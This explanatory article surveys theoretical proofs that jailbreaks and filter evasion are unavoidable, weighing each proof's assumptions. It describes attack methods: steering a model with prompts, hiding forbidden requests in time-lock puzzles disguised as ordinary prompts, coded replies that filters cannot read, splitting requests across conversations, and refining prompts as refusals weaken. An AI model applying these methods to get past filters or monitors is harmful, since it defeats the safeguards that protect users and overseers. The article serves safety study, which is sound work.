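P₋ is a badly behaved source of text, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model receives a prompt. The idea is that the model learned from many kinds of writer and continues a text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it, not that it contains an actual switch between the two sources. Safety training makes α small, and an attacker tries to supply text that a badly behaved writer would be much more likely to produce than a well-behaved one.

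The proof runs as follows.

1. Before any prompt, the odds of the bad source against the good one are α/(1 − α).
2. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, a prompt s multiplies those odds by P₋(s)/P₊(s).
3. Wolf and colleagues assume that the sources are distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each further sentence adds more than β, on average, to the natural logarithm of that ratio.
4. The average over prompts of n sentences therefore exceeds βn, so at least one such prompt multiplies the odds by more than e^(βn).
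5. The bad source becomes the likelier one once e^(βn) exceeds (1 − α)/α. For small α, this takes about ln(1/α)/β sentences.

Suppose that α is one in a million and β is 0.5, so that each well-chosen sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by about 1.65. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and dividing it by 0.5 gives about 28, the number of sentences needed for the bad source's weight to pass one half. The weight is only about 2% after 20 sentences and reaches 99.8% after 40.

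If the developer now suppresses the bad source a million times further, to one in a trillion, the attacker needs about 55 sentences, only twice as many as before, because the required prompt length grows with the logarithm of 1/α. At these lengths, the two sources are equally likely. Wolf and colleagues' full theorem shows that a longer prompt can bring the model's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to 1, to within a margin ε of the bad source's level or below it. That takes a further (ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β sentences, or about 12 for a margin of 0.01.

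The theorem extends to some common safeguards. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour lengthens the required attack roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and make the good source more probable, so the attacker has to write more. Generating k replies and sending the best adds ln(k)/β sentences to the required attack, or only about 14 for a thousand replies at β = 0.5.

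To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 13B chat, which Meta had trained to behave well. They could not extract a bad source from the model, so they trained a copy to show a particular bad behaviour and used the copy to generate the attack text. In one experiment, on agreeableness, they estimated that about three sentences would be enough, and the original model started to misbehave at around that length. Their estimates of β ranged from 5 to 20, far above the 0.5 in the example. But the traits they tested, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, are attitudes, and a model can adopt a hostile attitude without being able to explain how to make a weapon.

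From their measurements, the researchers also conjecture that safety training might partly defeat itself. They found β to be about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the same model before training. If training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to tell apart from good behaviour, each hostile sentence has more effect. With β five times larger, α would have to fall from one in a hundred to one in ten billion to keep the attack at the same length.

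### Where the mixture argument can fail

If α is exactly zero, no prompt can raise it. An exact zero is hard to achieve by training because language models generally give every possible continuation a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes a source that behaves badly on average after every prompt, not just a few improbable bad sentences, and nobody has isolated such a source in a real model.

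Refusals reveal little about the size of α. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how likely a model's continuations are to turn harmful, and notes that two models can refuse the same requests yet differ substantially on this measure. By Wolf and colleagues' argument, an attacker might need only a few extra sentences to overcome even a large difference.

The assumption about β is easier to challenge. It requires successive sentences to keep adding new evidence that the writer is badly behaved, but the hundredth hostile sentence may add little to the first ninety-nine. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models how language models learn from examples in a prompt, and in that model the total evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. Suppose, for illustration, that the total evidence after n sentences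 is √n. The attacker then needs about 190 sentences for a probability of one in a million and about 760 for one in a trillion, so doubling the logarithm of the probability quadruples the length of the prompt.

Wolf and colleagues allow for evidence that declines slowly in this way, which makes the attack longer but still possible. If the total evidence instead had a ceiling, a developer could lower α until the argument no longer produced a successful prompt. Their experiments measured the evidence only over short stretches of text, so they do not show whether such a ceiling exists.

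The theorem also assumes that prompts can be as long as necessary. Wolf and colleagues note that a length limit could in theory act as a safeguard, but it would have to be very tight for current chat systems. At β = 0.5, the theorem applies to a system that accepts a thousand sentences unless α is below about 10^(−217), and to one that accepts 20 sentences unless α is below about one in 22,000. Even a system to which the theorem doesn't apply might be unsafe, because the theorem gives a length that is sufficient for an attack, and shorter prompts may also work.

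The theorem's largest gap is outside filters, because it covers only what the model generates and not what the complete system returns. The extension to several replies doesn't cover filters either, because its procedure always sends one of the replies, even if all of them are bad. A filter can withhold every reply, so the filter for the word "purple" still works whatever α and β are. For vaguer policies, the problem shifts from the model to the filter, which may also make mistakes.

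*Blink of an eye* (2025) proposes a jailbreak detector that uses the ratio between the probabilities an unaligned and an aligned model give to the same text. If the ratio is high, the detector treats the text as a probable jailbreak. The prompts in Wolf and colleagues' proof work because they have a high ratio of this kind, so a good enough detector would catch them. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for other prompts, but the proof does not cover those.

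### The bounded adversary

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) return to geometry in *Mission Impossible*. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker keeps the harmful concept and changes only the query. The concept determines which informative replies are possible, and the query affects how likely each one is.

For a harmful concept with n possible replies, the model's behaviour is a list of n probabilities that add up to 1. Su and colleagues treat this list as a point in a geometric space. The point is in the harmful zone if the harmful replies' combined probability is at least a small threshold p, and in the safety zone otherwise. The threshold is small because an attacker can ask repeatedly, and at p = 1% about a hundred tries should yield one harmful reply. Safety training is meant to put the point in the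 safety zone, and the attacker tries to move it out by rewording the query. Su and colleagues call the attacker ε-bounded because no rewording moves the point by more than ε.

The sizes of the zones depend on how many of the possible replies are harmful. Suppose there are 1,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, and p is 1%. A list of probabilities chosen at random gives the harmful replies a combined probability of about 10% on average, well above p, so the harmful zone fills nearly the whole space. With only five harmful replies, the average is 0.5%, and most of the space is safe. Su and colleagues argue that real models resemble the first case, because training data contain many ways to express harmful content and developers can write only a limited number of safe alternatives. Most of the remaining safe points are then close to the harmful zone, because of concentration of measure.

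Their theorem gives the probability that the attacker succeeds as at least:

1 − γₛ · (1 − Φ(a + √(n − 1) · ε))

Here Φ is the cumulative probability under the standard bell curve, and a increases with the share of harmful replies. The factor γₛ measures how densely training concentrates models, relative to an even spread, in the part of the safety zone more than ε from the harmful zone. If γₛ is moderate, the result is close to 1 when n is large or the share of harmful replies is high. Su and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are unavoidable under their assumptions.

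The formula has the same weakness as the one for images. Safety training is meant to concentrate models in the safest region, so γₛ may be enormous, and a large enough value makes the bound useless. The paper does not measure γₛ for any real model. The probability also concerns models drawn at random from those that training might produce, so even a result of 99% would not show whether a particular released model belonged to the other 1%.

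The assumption of a "bounded" attacker is stronger than it sounds. It limits how far a query can move the model, but it also means that queries can move the model up to that limit towards the harmful zone. A sceptic would dispute this second part, because no rewording moves a system that gives every harmful request the same refusal. Su and colleagues exclude such systems by assuming that safety training leaves the harmful replies possible. They cite experiments that extracted such replies by changing how a model chooses its words, but a user of a hosted chat service may be unable to change those settings.

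The theory led to a modest practical improvement. Ordinary safety training discourages a model from answering very differently from its earlier version, even on harmful requests, where the earlier version may give harmful replies. For those requests, Su and colleagues changed the comparison by adding a reminder about ethical standards to the earlier version's prompt. The share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over 11 attack methods, fell from 42% to 37% on the HarmBench collection and from 28% to 21% on 100 requests from another collection, AdvBench. The model's score on a test of helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

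### Can some input produce any output?

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved, without assumptions about mixtures or zones, that networks built like OpenAI's GPT models are almost always surjective, meaning that for every possible output, some input produces it. "Almost always" means that a random choice of the network's weights would have zero probability of hitting an exception. The result does not depend on the details of training, so the researchers conclude that, in theory, safety training cannot prevent such a network from producing harmful outputs.

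The proof relies on a common design in which each layer of the network rescales its input to a standard size, processes the rescaled version and adds the result to the original input. The processed part stays within fixed limits, but the original input can be any size. Roughly speaking, an attacker can therefore choose an input that cancels the processed part and leaves any desired output.

That attacker needs more freedom than a chat user has. The theorem concerns inputs made of arbitrary real numbers, but a chat user can enter only fragments from a fixed vocabulary, each of which the model converts into a fixed list of numbers. If message length is limited, there are finitely many possible messages, so they can produce only finitely many of the outputs in the theorem. Someone with a copy of the model can feed it numbers directly, but a guarantee would exclude that attacker anyway. Jiang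 and Haghtalab add that their proof shows only that a suitable input exists, and that finding it might take more computation or information than an attacker has.

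## Proofs that a forbidden request can be disguised or split

Limits on computing power can also work against the defender. A chat service has to judge each request within seconds, and its filters usually have far less computing power than the model they protect. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography to prove that filters with this disadvantage cannot catch every forbidden request. An attacker can hide the request inside an ordinary-looking prompt in a way that the model has time to uncover but the filter does not.

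### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle is a problem that its creator can set quickly but that takes anyone else a known, fairly long time to solve. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the standard version in 1996. The creator multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, picks a random number r, and publishes r and n. The solution is:

r^(2^t) mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. A solver squares r, takes the remainder, and repeats this on the result until they have done t squarings. Each squaring uses the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't speed up the work. The creator knows p and q, so they can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

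If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16 at once. If n is 2,048 bits long, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications even when t is a billion.

The proof also needs the puzzle to look random, in a sense that cryptographers define precisely. Let F be a test that returns 1 or 0, and let X and Y be samples from two sources of text. The test's advantage is:

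|Pr[F(X) = 1] − Pr[F(Y) = 1]|

The sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning the advantage eventually falls below 1/λ^c for every constant c as the key length λ grows. Someone with unlimited time might still tell them apart.

### Hiding a request in an ordinary prompt

The attack works as follows.

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts the forbidden request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
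2. The attacker scrambles the puzzle so that, together with the encrypted request, it looks like a string of random bits to anyone who has not solved it.
3. The attacker runs a language model that writes ordinary prompts. Such a model needs random bits to choose its words, and the attacker supplies the disguised bits instead. The result is, say, a question about pruning roses.
4. The receiving model works backwards from the words of the question to the bits that produced them.
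5. It solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. If nothing decrypts, it answers the question about roses.

Recovering the bits from the text is tricky. If three of four possible bit patterns lead to the same word, that word alone does not reveal which pattern occurred. Ball and colleagues use the leftover randomness to help choose the following words, so that the whole text determines the bits.

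A filter that could tell disguised prompts from ordinary ones could also tell the puzzle from random bits. By assumption, no filter can do that unless it has time to solve the puzzle. For every filter F that is fast enough to fall under the theorem, therefore:

|Pr[F blocks a disguised prompt] − Pr[F blocks an ordinary prompt]| ≤ δ

If δ is 0.1% and the filter blocks 0.1% of ordinary prompts, it blocks at most 0.2% of disguised ones. To block most disguised prompts, it would have to block most ordinary prompts too. In the formal theorem, δ shrinks like a power of 1/λ. This is slower than cryptographers usually require, but δ can still be made as small as one likes by increasing λ.

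The theorem has two conditions that matter in practice. Ordinary prompts must vary enough to carry the hidden bits, so the theorem doesn't apply to a service whose users choose from a short menu. The filter must also be much faster than the model. If the model takes t steps per token, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^ε steps, for some ε below 1. If ε were one half and t a trillion, that limit would be a million steps. The theorem would not cover a filter that always had a tenth of the model's computing power.

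Ball and colleagues argue that real filters are weak enough for the result to be relevant, noting that the largest version of Meta's Llama Guard has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading chat models have. But the puzzle's difficulty depends on the number of steps taken in sequence, which is different from model size. The more relevant gap may be between a filter that reads a prompt once and a model that reasons at length or runs programs before it answers.

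### A model built to be fooled

The receiving model has to look for puzzles, solve them and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues take a model M and construct a new one, M′, that does this. They do not claim that existing models do. *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that the theorem therefore does not show that any particular released model can be jailbroken.

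Ball and colleagues justify the construction with the case of an outside body, such as a regulator, that has to filter a model it cannot inspect. Its filter would have to work for every possible model, including M′. A regulator that distrusts the developer therefore has good reason not to rely on an external filter, and the paper recommends giving auditors access to the model's internals. M′ is less of a concern for a developer filtering its own model, because the developer did not build M′.

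The theorem also does not cover refusal training. M′ answers a disguised request as M would answer the plain one, so if M refuses the plain request, M′ refuses the disguised one. The theorem shows that the filter adds almost no protection against these prompts, but the system might still refuse them.

The paper's experiments test much cruder disguises. Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts through two filters, Llama Guard 2, which let through 34% of them, and Google's ShieldGemma, which let through 79%. When the researchers put the prompts into simple codes, Llama Guard let through between 66% and 88%, depending on the code, and ShieldGemma between 78% and 92%. For an attack to succeed, the model must then decode the prompt and comply. The paper gives two examples of this step on a leading model, both with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

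These results support the theory only loosely. Encoded text lacks the ordinary appearance of the theorem's prompts, and a filter could block any text it cannot decode. A shortage of computing power also does not explain all the failures. In tests of complete systems, some harmful exchanges passed the filters even though two of the three models behind them had fewer parameters than Llama Guard 2.

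### Filters on the output

An output filter has access to the reply as well as the prompt, and it may take longer to run than the model. Ball and colleagues prove that such a filter can still miss harmful replies. For every model M and every prompt x, they construct a model M′ and a measure of harm. The measure rates the replies of M′ to harmful prompts as harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish those replies from M's replies to x. M′ hides a time-lock puzzle in its reply by the same method, and computing the measure involves solving the puzzle and rating its contents.

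The result depends on this measure of harm. Ball and colleagues say that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise, as with the word "purple". They have in mind replies whose harm emerges only later, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain kinds of client. The paper measures harm by what eventually happens in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can have access to in advance.

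A puzzle hard enough to defeat every efficient filter would also be too hard for any user to solve, so the reply hidden in it would not help a criminal. An easier puzzle is more worrying. If the filter has one second and the user has a week, a reply hidden in a puzzle that takes a day to solve would get past the filter, and the user could still read it.

Ball and colleagues prove two more results about input filters, both assuming that the model actively cooperates with the attacker. The results cover every filter that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length.

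| What the filter reads | Filters that fail | What the model does | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Those much faster than the model | Finds and solves puzzles in prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Prompts | All polynomial-time filters | Shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist |
| Prompts | All polynomial-time filters | Publishes a key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists |
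| Prompts and replies | All efficient filters, even ones slower than the model | Hides puzzles in replies | Time-lock puzzles exist |

A filter that rewrites prompts, as AlcaTRAz does, cannot reliably stop disguised requests. Ball and colleagues show that if someone can mark a text so that the mark survives a certain class of edits, an attacker can hide a request that survives the same edits.

### What it costs to escape

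A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzle. But it cannot identify which prompts contain one, so it would have to do the extra work on every prompt, which could double the cost of the service and delay every reply. Ball and colleagues, whose paper was first titled *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability.

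Marinov and Fitzgerald add that a filter as capable as the model is just as hard to align, and that attackers might design inputs to fool the filter itself. Ball and colleagues raise a similar objection to "Scientist AI", a system proposed by Yoshua Bengio and others that would explain the world without pursuing goals and could supervise riskier systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a supervisor must be as intelligent as the systems it oversees, so Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would run the riskier systems at all. One answer is that two systems may be harder to fool than one, though that is not a guarantee.

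Monitoring the model's internal activity seems to take less computation. M′ has to decrypt the request before it can answer, so the plain request exists somewhere inside the computation, and the monitor doesn't have to repeat the decryption. Anthropic's newer filters use a detector of this general kind. But the monitor needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually lack, and someone has to show that it interprets them correctly.

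Access alone does not settle that. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes how a company could build a model for a client, insert a backdoor that responds to a secret key, and sell the key. An honest developer doesn't have to worry about its own backdoors, but must still rely on a detector that learned from examples and can make mistakes.

The developer could also train the model not to process disguised input, which would defeat the construction because M′ works only by decoding. But this would make the model less useful to legitimate users, who ask models to translate rare languages, unpack data files and work out what obscure programs do. A better rule would let the model decode the text and then treat the result as if the user had written it plainly. That rule depends on refusal training, though, and Ball and colleagues report that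 an attack inspired by their work got several released models to decode harmful requests and answer them.

### The hardness assumptions after the discoveries of 2026

Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles or one-way functions exist. The standard puzzle relies on the assumption that repeated squaring has no shortcut for someone who does not know p and q. Anyone who could factor n quickly would learn p and q and could use the creator's shortcut.

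In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI posted refutations of a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that certain logic problems take exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). A simpler refutation followed about a month later (Cook, 2026, *An elementary refutation of ETH*). Ball and colleagues' proofs do not use the hypothesis, but they do need problems that cannot be solved in polynomial time for typical random keys. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps, for example, is faster than exponential but not polynomial.

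*Deterministic Factoring in Time N^(o(1))* (Rousseau, 2026) uses the refutation's counting method to prove that a deterministic algorithm can factor any number N in a number of steps that grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. The best previous bound of this kind was roughly N^(1/5). The new bound doesn't make the puzzle's numbers any easier to factor in practice, because the number field sieve, the method behind the largest factoring records, already appears to run that fast, although nobody has fully proved it.

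The lattice results that Anthropic published on November 30 affect a possible replacement for the puzzle. Ball and colleagues mention puzzles based on learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from many slightly wrong equations, because a large quantum computer would break the other constructions. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) writes that two structured versions of this problem no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though the new algorithm is impractical. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that a review panel found no new attack for conventional computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices. The proof based on repeated squaring is unaffected, and a lattice puzzle would be affected only if it used the structured kind.

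*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a US statement of December 2 that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography now in use. The next day, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), a British official confirmed a further discovery as new and valid but would not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns factoring. US guidance that week still suggested 3,072-bit RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring, as a stopgap. That would be odd advice if numbers of this size had become easy to factor. If repeated squaring did fail, the theorem would lose its standard puzzle, but that would not make any filter reliable.

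### Replies in code

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had earlier given three arguments against filters in *LLM Censorship* (2023), which they revised as *Position* (2024). The first applies Rice's theorem to filters that must judge what a program does. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which are finite, and that attackers may be unable to find or exploit the cases that no filter can decide.

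Glukhov and colleagues' argument from codes does apply to messages of limited length. Suppose a bakery's chat assistant may talk about cakes but must not reveal a secret recipe. A user who asks for the recipe to be written in a private code gets a reply that the user can read but the filter cannot. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that a coded reply is as forbidden as the original if the user knows the code.

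Some reversible code swaps the permitted reply "We open at nine" with the recipe. A filter that checks only the reply, with no information about which codes the user knows, cannot rule out that "We open at nine" is the recipe in disguise, so it has to block the sentence. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted reply, so the filter must block everything unless the policy forbids nothing.

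The proof is valid, but its definition of a forbidden reply is very broad. A user would already need the recipe to describe a code in which "We open at nine" stands for it. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers seldom have such knowledge and would use a general code, such as one that replaces each letter with another. In an appendix, they report an exchange in which GPT-4-turbo gave unsafe coded replies that other models did not identify as harmful.

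The user also has to explain the code to the model, and a filter that reads the prompt may see the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover filters that examine both sides of the conversation, but note that the explanation may itself be a complicated program, in which case Rice's theorem applies again. Ball and colleagues' construction needs no explanation or shared secret, because the user can decode the reply by spending enough time on it. It also avoids unreadable text, which could give the disguise away.

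### A forbidden whole from permitted parts

Instead of disguising a forbidden request, a user may split it into questions that are each acceptable. At the bakery, a customer with an allergy may ask what a cake contains, someone on a diet may ask how much fat and sugar is in a slice, and an amateur baker may ask about oven temperatures. The assistant is right to answer each of them. But one person who asks all three questions in separate conversations, and knows how cakes are made, can come close to the secret recipe.

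Glukhov and colleagues call these requests "mosaic prompts". The user splits a forbidden text into permitted parts, obtains each part separately and then combines them. The researchers note an early version in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots, each forbidden to harm people, perform acts that seem innocent but combine to poison someone.

Let S(x) and U again stand for the system's reply and the unsafe outputs, and let C stand for the way the user combines the replies. A mosaic attack has this form:

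S(x₁) ∉ U, …, S(xₖ) ∉ U, but C(S(x₁), …, S(xₖ)) ∈ U

Even if the worst-case guarantee holds for every conversation, a user can still obtain the forbidden result by splitting the request across several conversations, accounts or companies. Treating each whole conversation as a single input does not prevent this. Whether a reply contributes to harm then depends on what the user has already received elsewhere, which no filter can determine from the reply alone.

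Even if the system can give only two replies, such as "yes" and "no", a user can recover a forbidden text one bit at a time, provided the model will work out the text internally and answer questions about it. A recipe of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, takes 8,000 questions. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that an output filter can stop this with certainty only if it permits only one possible reply. The attack assumes that no input filter blocks the questions and that the model answers them accurately.

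To split a task, the user must also know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A system that supplies the alphabet, for example, has not given away a recipe, because a user who knows how to arrange the letters into the recipe already has it. Splitting is most dangerous when the parts are hard to make but easy to assemble. Glukhov and colleagues cite work in which researchers used a model to generate the parts of phishing attacks, which trick people into giving away passwords. They say that other risks need to be assessed case by case.

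### What monitoring across conversations can add

A provider that compares conversations can notice that the same account asked about ingredients on Monday, sugar on Tuesday and oven temperatures on Wednesday, which a filter on any single conversation would miss. It could also limit each account to 100 yes-or-no questions. The user who needs 8,000 answers would then need 80 accounts, which the provider may be able to link through payment details or identity checks.

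A million conversations contain about 500 billion pairs and more than 10^17 groups of three, far too many for a monitor to compare, so the provider has to guess which conversations belong together. Many innocent customers will also have asked the same questions as the recipe thief. Stopping them all would make the assistant less useful, and keeping enough records to tell them apart would intrude on their privacy. If the monitor works only after the assistant has answered, the thief will already have the recipe when the provider closes the account.

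When a user divides a task among several companies, no one company can see the whole task. The user can also run a downloaded model on a private computer, where no company keeps a record, or look up one of the parts in a book. Glukhov and colleagues say that spreading the parts in this way makes tracking impossible. That is a fair description when the companies do not share records, but it is too strong when the user has several accounts at one company, because the company can sometimes link them.

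Glukhov and colleagues suggest that a developer could restrict the system to approved templates for inputs and outputs, so that it works like a large lookup table. In principle, the developer could then check every combination of replies up to a fixed number, though there might be far too many to check. The system would also lose most of its flexibility. For models connected to other software, they propose access controls that keep untrusted inputs away from sensitive data and tools. These controls can restrict what the model does inside the company's own systems, but they can't control what a user does with several harmless answers.

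## How far the comparison with hallucination holds

Researchers have made a similar claim about hallucination, proving that under certain conditions no language model can avoid producing plausible falsehoods. Most of these proofs are sound, but popular summaries tend to leave out the conditions. Some of the same researchers deny that chat systems will inevitably hallucinate, and their reasons help show what a guarantee against jailbreaks would require.

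### The diagonal argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat the truth as a function that gives one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, it gives a different output for at least one input. The proof lists models and inputs in a table and then constructs a truth that every model gets wrong. A small version has three models and three questions whose answers are numbers:

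| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 2 | **9** | 9 |
| Model C | 5 | 0 | **3** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 10 | 4 |

Each correct answer is one more than the bold number above it. Model A therefore gets question 1 wrong, Model B question 2 and Model C question 3. If someone adds a fourth model, we can add a fourth question that it gets wrong. The method works for any list of models that a program can generate. All current models fit on such a list because each finishes within a polynomial time limit.

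Each stage of a model's training has its own row, so more training does not help. Having a model check its own work does not help either, because the model and its checks together form another row. Xu and colleagues also show how to produce infinitely many errors. They make the correct answer to question 3 differ from the replies of Models A, B and C, the answer to question 4 differ from those of the first four models, and so on. Each model is then wrong on the question that matches its place in the list and on every later question.

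The argument's weakness is that the truth it uses depends on the models. If a program can compute a given truth, that program is itself a model that never errs on it. The theorem shows that no training method can learn every possible truth, but it does not identify a real-world question that a given model must get wrong. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a version in which every possible model errs on the same truth, but no program can compute that truth.

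Xu and colleagues list some realistic tasks that are beyond current models, such as writing out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2^n of these strings, more than a trillion at n = 40, and no polynomial-time model can finish the list for every n. But a model could reply that the list is too long without making anything up.

### Facts seen only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) use statistics instead. They consider arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from general rules, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. The share of training examples whose fact appears only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will contain a new fact. Similarly, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting should have about a one in five chance of being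 a new species.

On average, a calibrated model produces statements about as often as they occur in the kind of text it learned from. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, pushes it towards calibration. In this example, about a fifth of a calibrated model's output would be statements missing from its training data. The model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that fifth would be false.

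With at least 99% probability, and under a further assumption about how unseen facts are distributed:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 · (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. M is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, and C measures how miscalibrated the model is.

Suppose there are a million documents, 200,000 of them contain a fact found nowhere else, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. Then M is 0.2, the third term is 0.0003 and the last is 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model hallucinates in at least 19.3% of its statements. If C is 0.15, the bound falls to 4.3%. If C is 0.2, the bound is negative and no longer rules out a model that never hallucinates.

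Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Later training often makes a model less calibrated and less prone to hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala also find no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear many times in the training data, or on arithmetic, where a model can learn the rules.

However, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that produces statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not prevent this if the model still produces new statements. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so it does not account for anything a model could work out for itself. The result also does not apply to a model that only repeats its training data, provided the data are correct.

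### Saying "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions and a calculator to do sums, and otherwise says "I don't know". They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been through only the first stage of training.

Adam Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination in finished products largely on the way developers test models. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore always has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a blind guess at a birthday, which is right about once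 in 365 tries. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. At a threshold of 90%, a correct answer earns one point, an error loses nine, and abstaining scores zero. A model that is 95% sure of an answer can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer. A model that is only 80% sure can expect to lose a point, so it should abstain. Even a model that judges its confidence perfectly will make mistakes under this rule, because nearly a tenth of the answers it gives at just over 90% confidence will be wrong.

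### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Even infinitely many errors may not matter if users almost never encounter them. Suppose half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words, an eighth are three words, and so on. There are infinitely many questions of more than 30 words, but together they make up only about one question in a billion, so a model could get all of them wrong and few people would notice.

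Suzuki and colleagues prove that a training method can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, even for a truth that every model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. Their method memorises the answers to short questions. With enough training data, the data will include nearly every short question that users ask, and longer questions are rare. The researchers do not suggest building such a system, because the data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions. But the proof shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain how often real models hallucinate. Suzuki and colleagues attribute practical problems to the data or the algorithm instead.

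The proof assumes that the training answers are correct and that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. The second assumption is reasonable for people who just want an answer, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that distribution.

### Where the parallel holds

Both claims have the same logical form. Every system in some class fails on at least one input, by producing either a falsehood or an output in the unsafe set U.

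A system that refuses everything is a counterexample to both claims. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but their formal definition counts "I don't know" as an error unless it is the correct output.

However, a model loses less by declining to answer to avoid hallucination than by declining to prevent a jailbreak. A model that says "I don't know" when asked for an unfamiliar birthday gives up only the chance of a lucky guess, while one that refuses a chemistry question it could have answered withholds real knowledge, including from students and safety inspectors. Developers can therefore let a model admit ignorance more freely than they can let it refuse questions it could answer.

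Deciding when to decline is also harder for jailbreaks than for hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answers are accurate, so a developer can train the model to abstain when it is unsure. Unlike a fact such as a birthday, a person attempting a jailbreak can adapt, and can keep rewording a request until the filter rates it as harmless.

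The diagonal argument does not usefully transfer to jailbreaks. For any finished system, we could write a policy that forbids whatever it replied to "Good morning". The system would violate that policy, just as each model in the table gets an answer wrong. But nobody would call this a jailbreak, because a developer chooses the policy first and then builds the system to follow it.

### One prompt in a billion

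Suppose a system fails on a particular set of prompts, and an ordinary prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of being in that set. A test of a million ordinary prompts then has only about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that random testing on this scale can hardly distinguish such a system from one that never fails.

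If a model fails on one in a billion ordinary prompts, a billion such prompts have a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day, so even very rare failures will happen. If each failure is a wrong birthday, a developer can reasonably call one or two a day negligible.

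An attacker, unlike an ordinary user, searches for prompts that cause failures. Suppose that a prompt causes a failure only if 30 yes-or-no choices about its wording are all right. There are 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion, so an attacker who tries them blindly will need more than half a billion attempts on average. But if the attacker can tell from the replies whether each change has helped, for example because the refusals become less firm, they can settle the choices one at a time. They will then need at most 31 attempts to find the prompt, which will work every time they reuse it.

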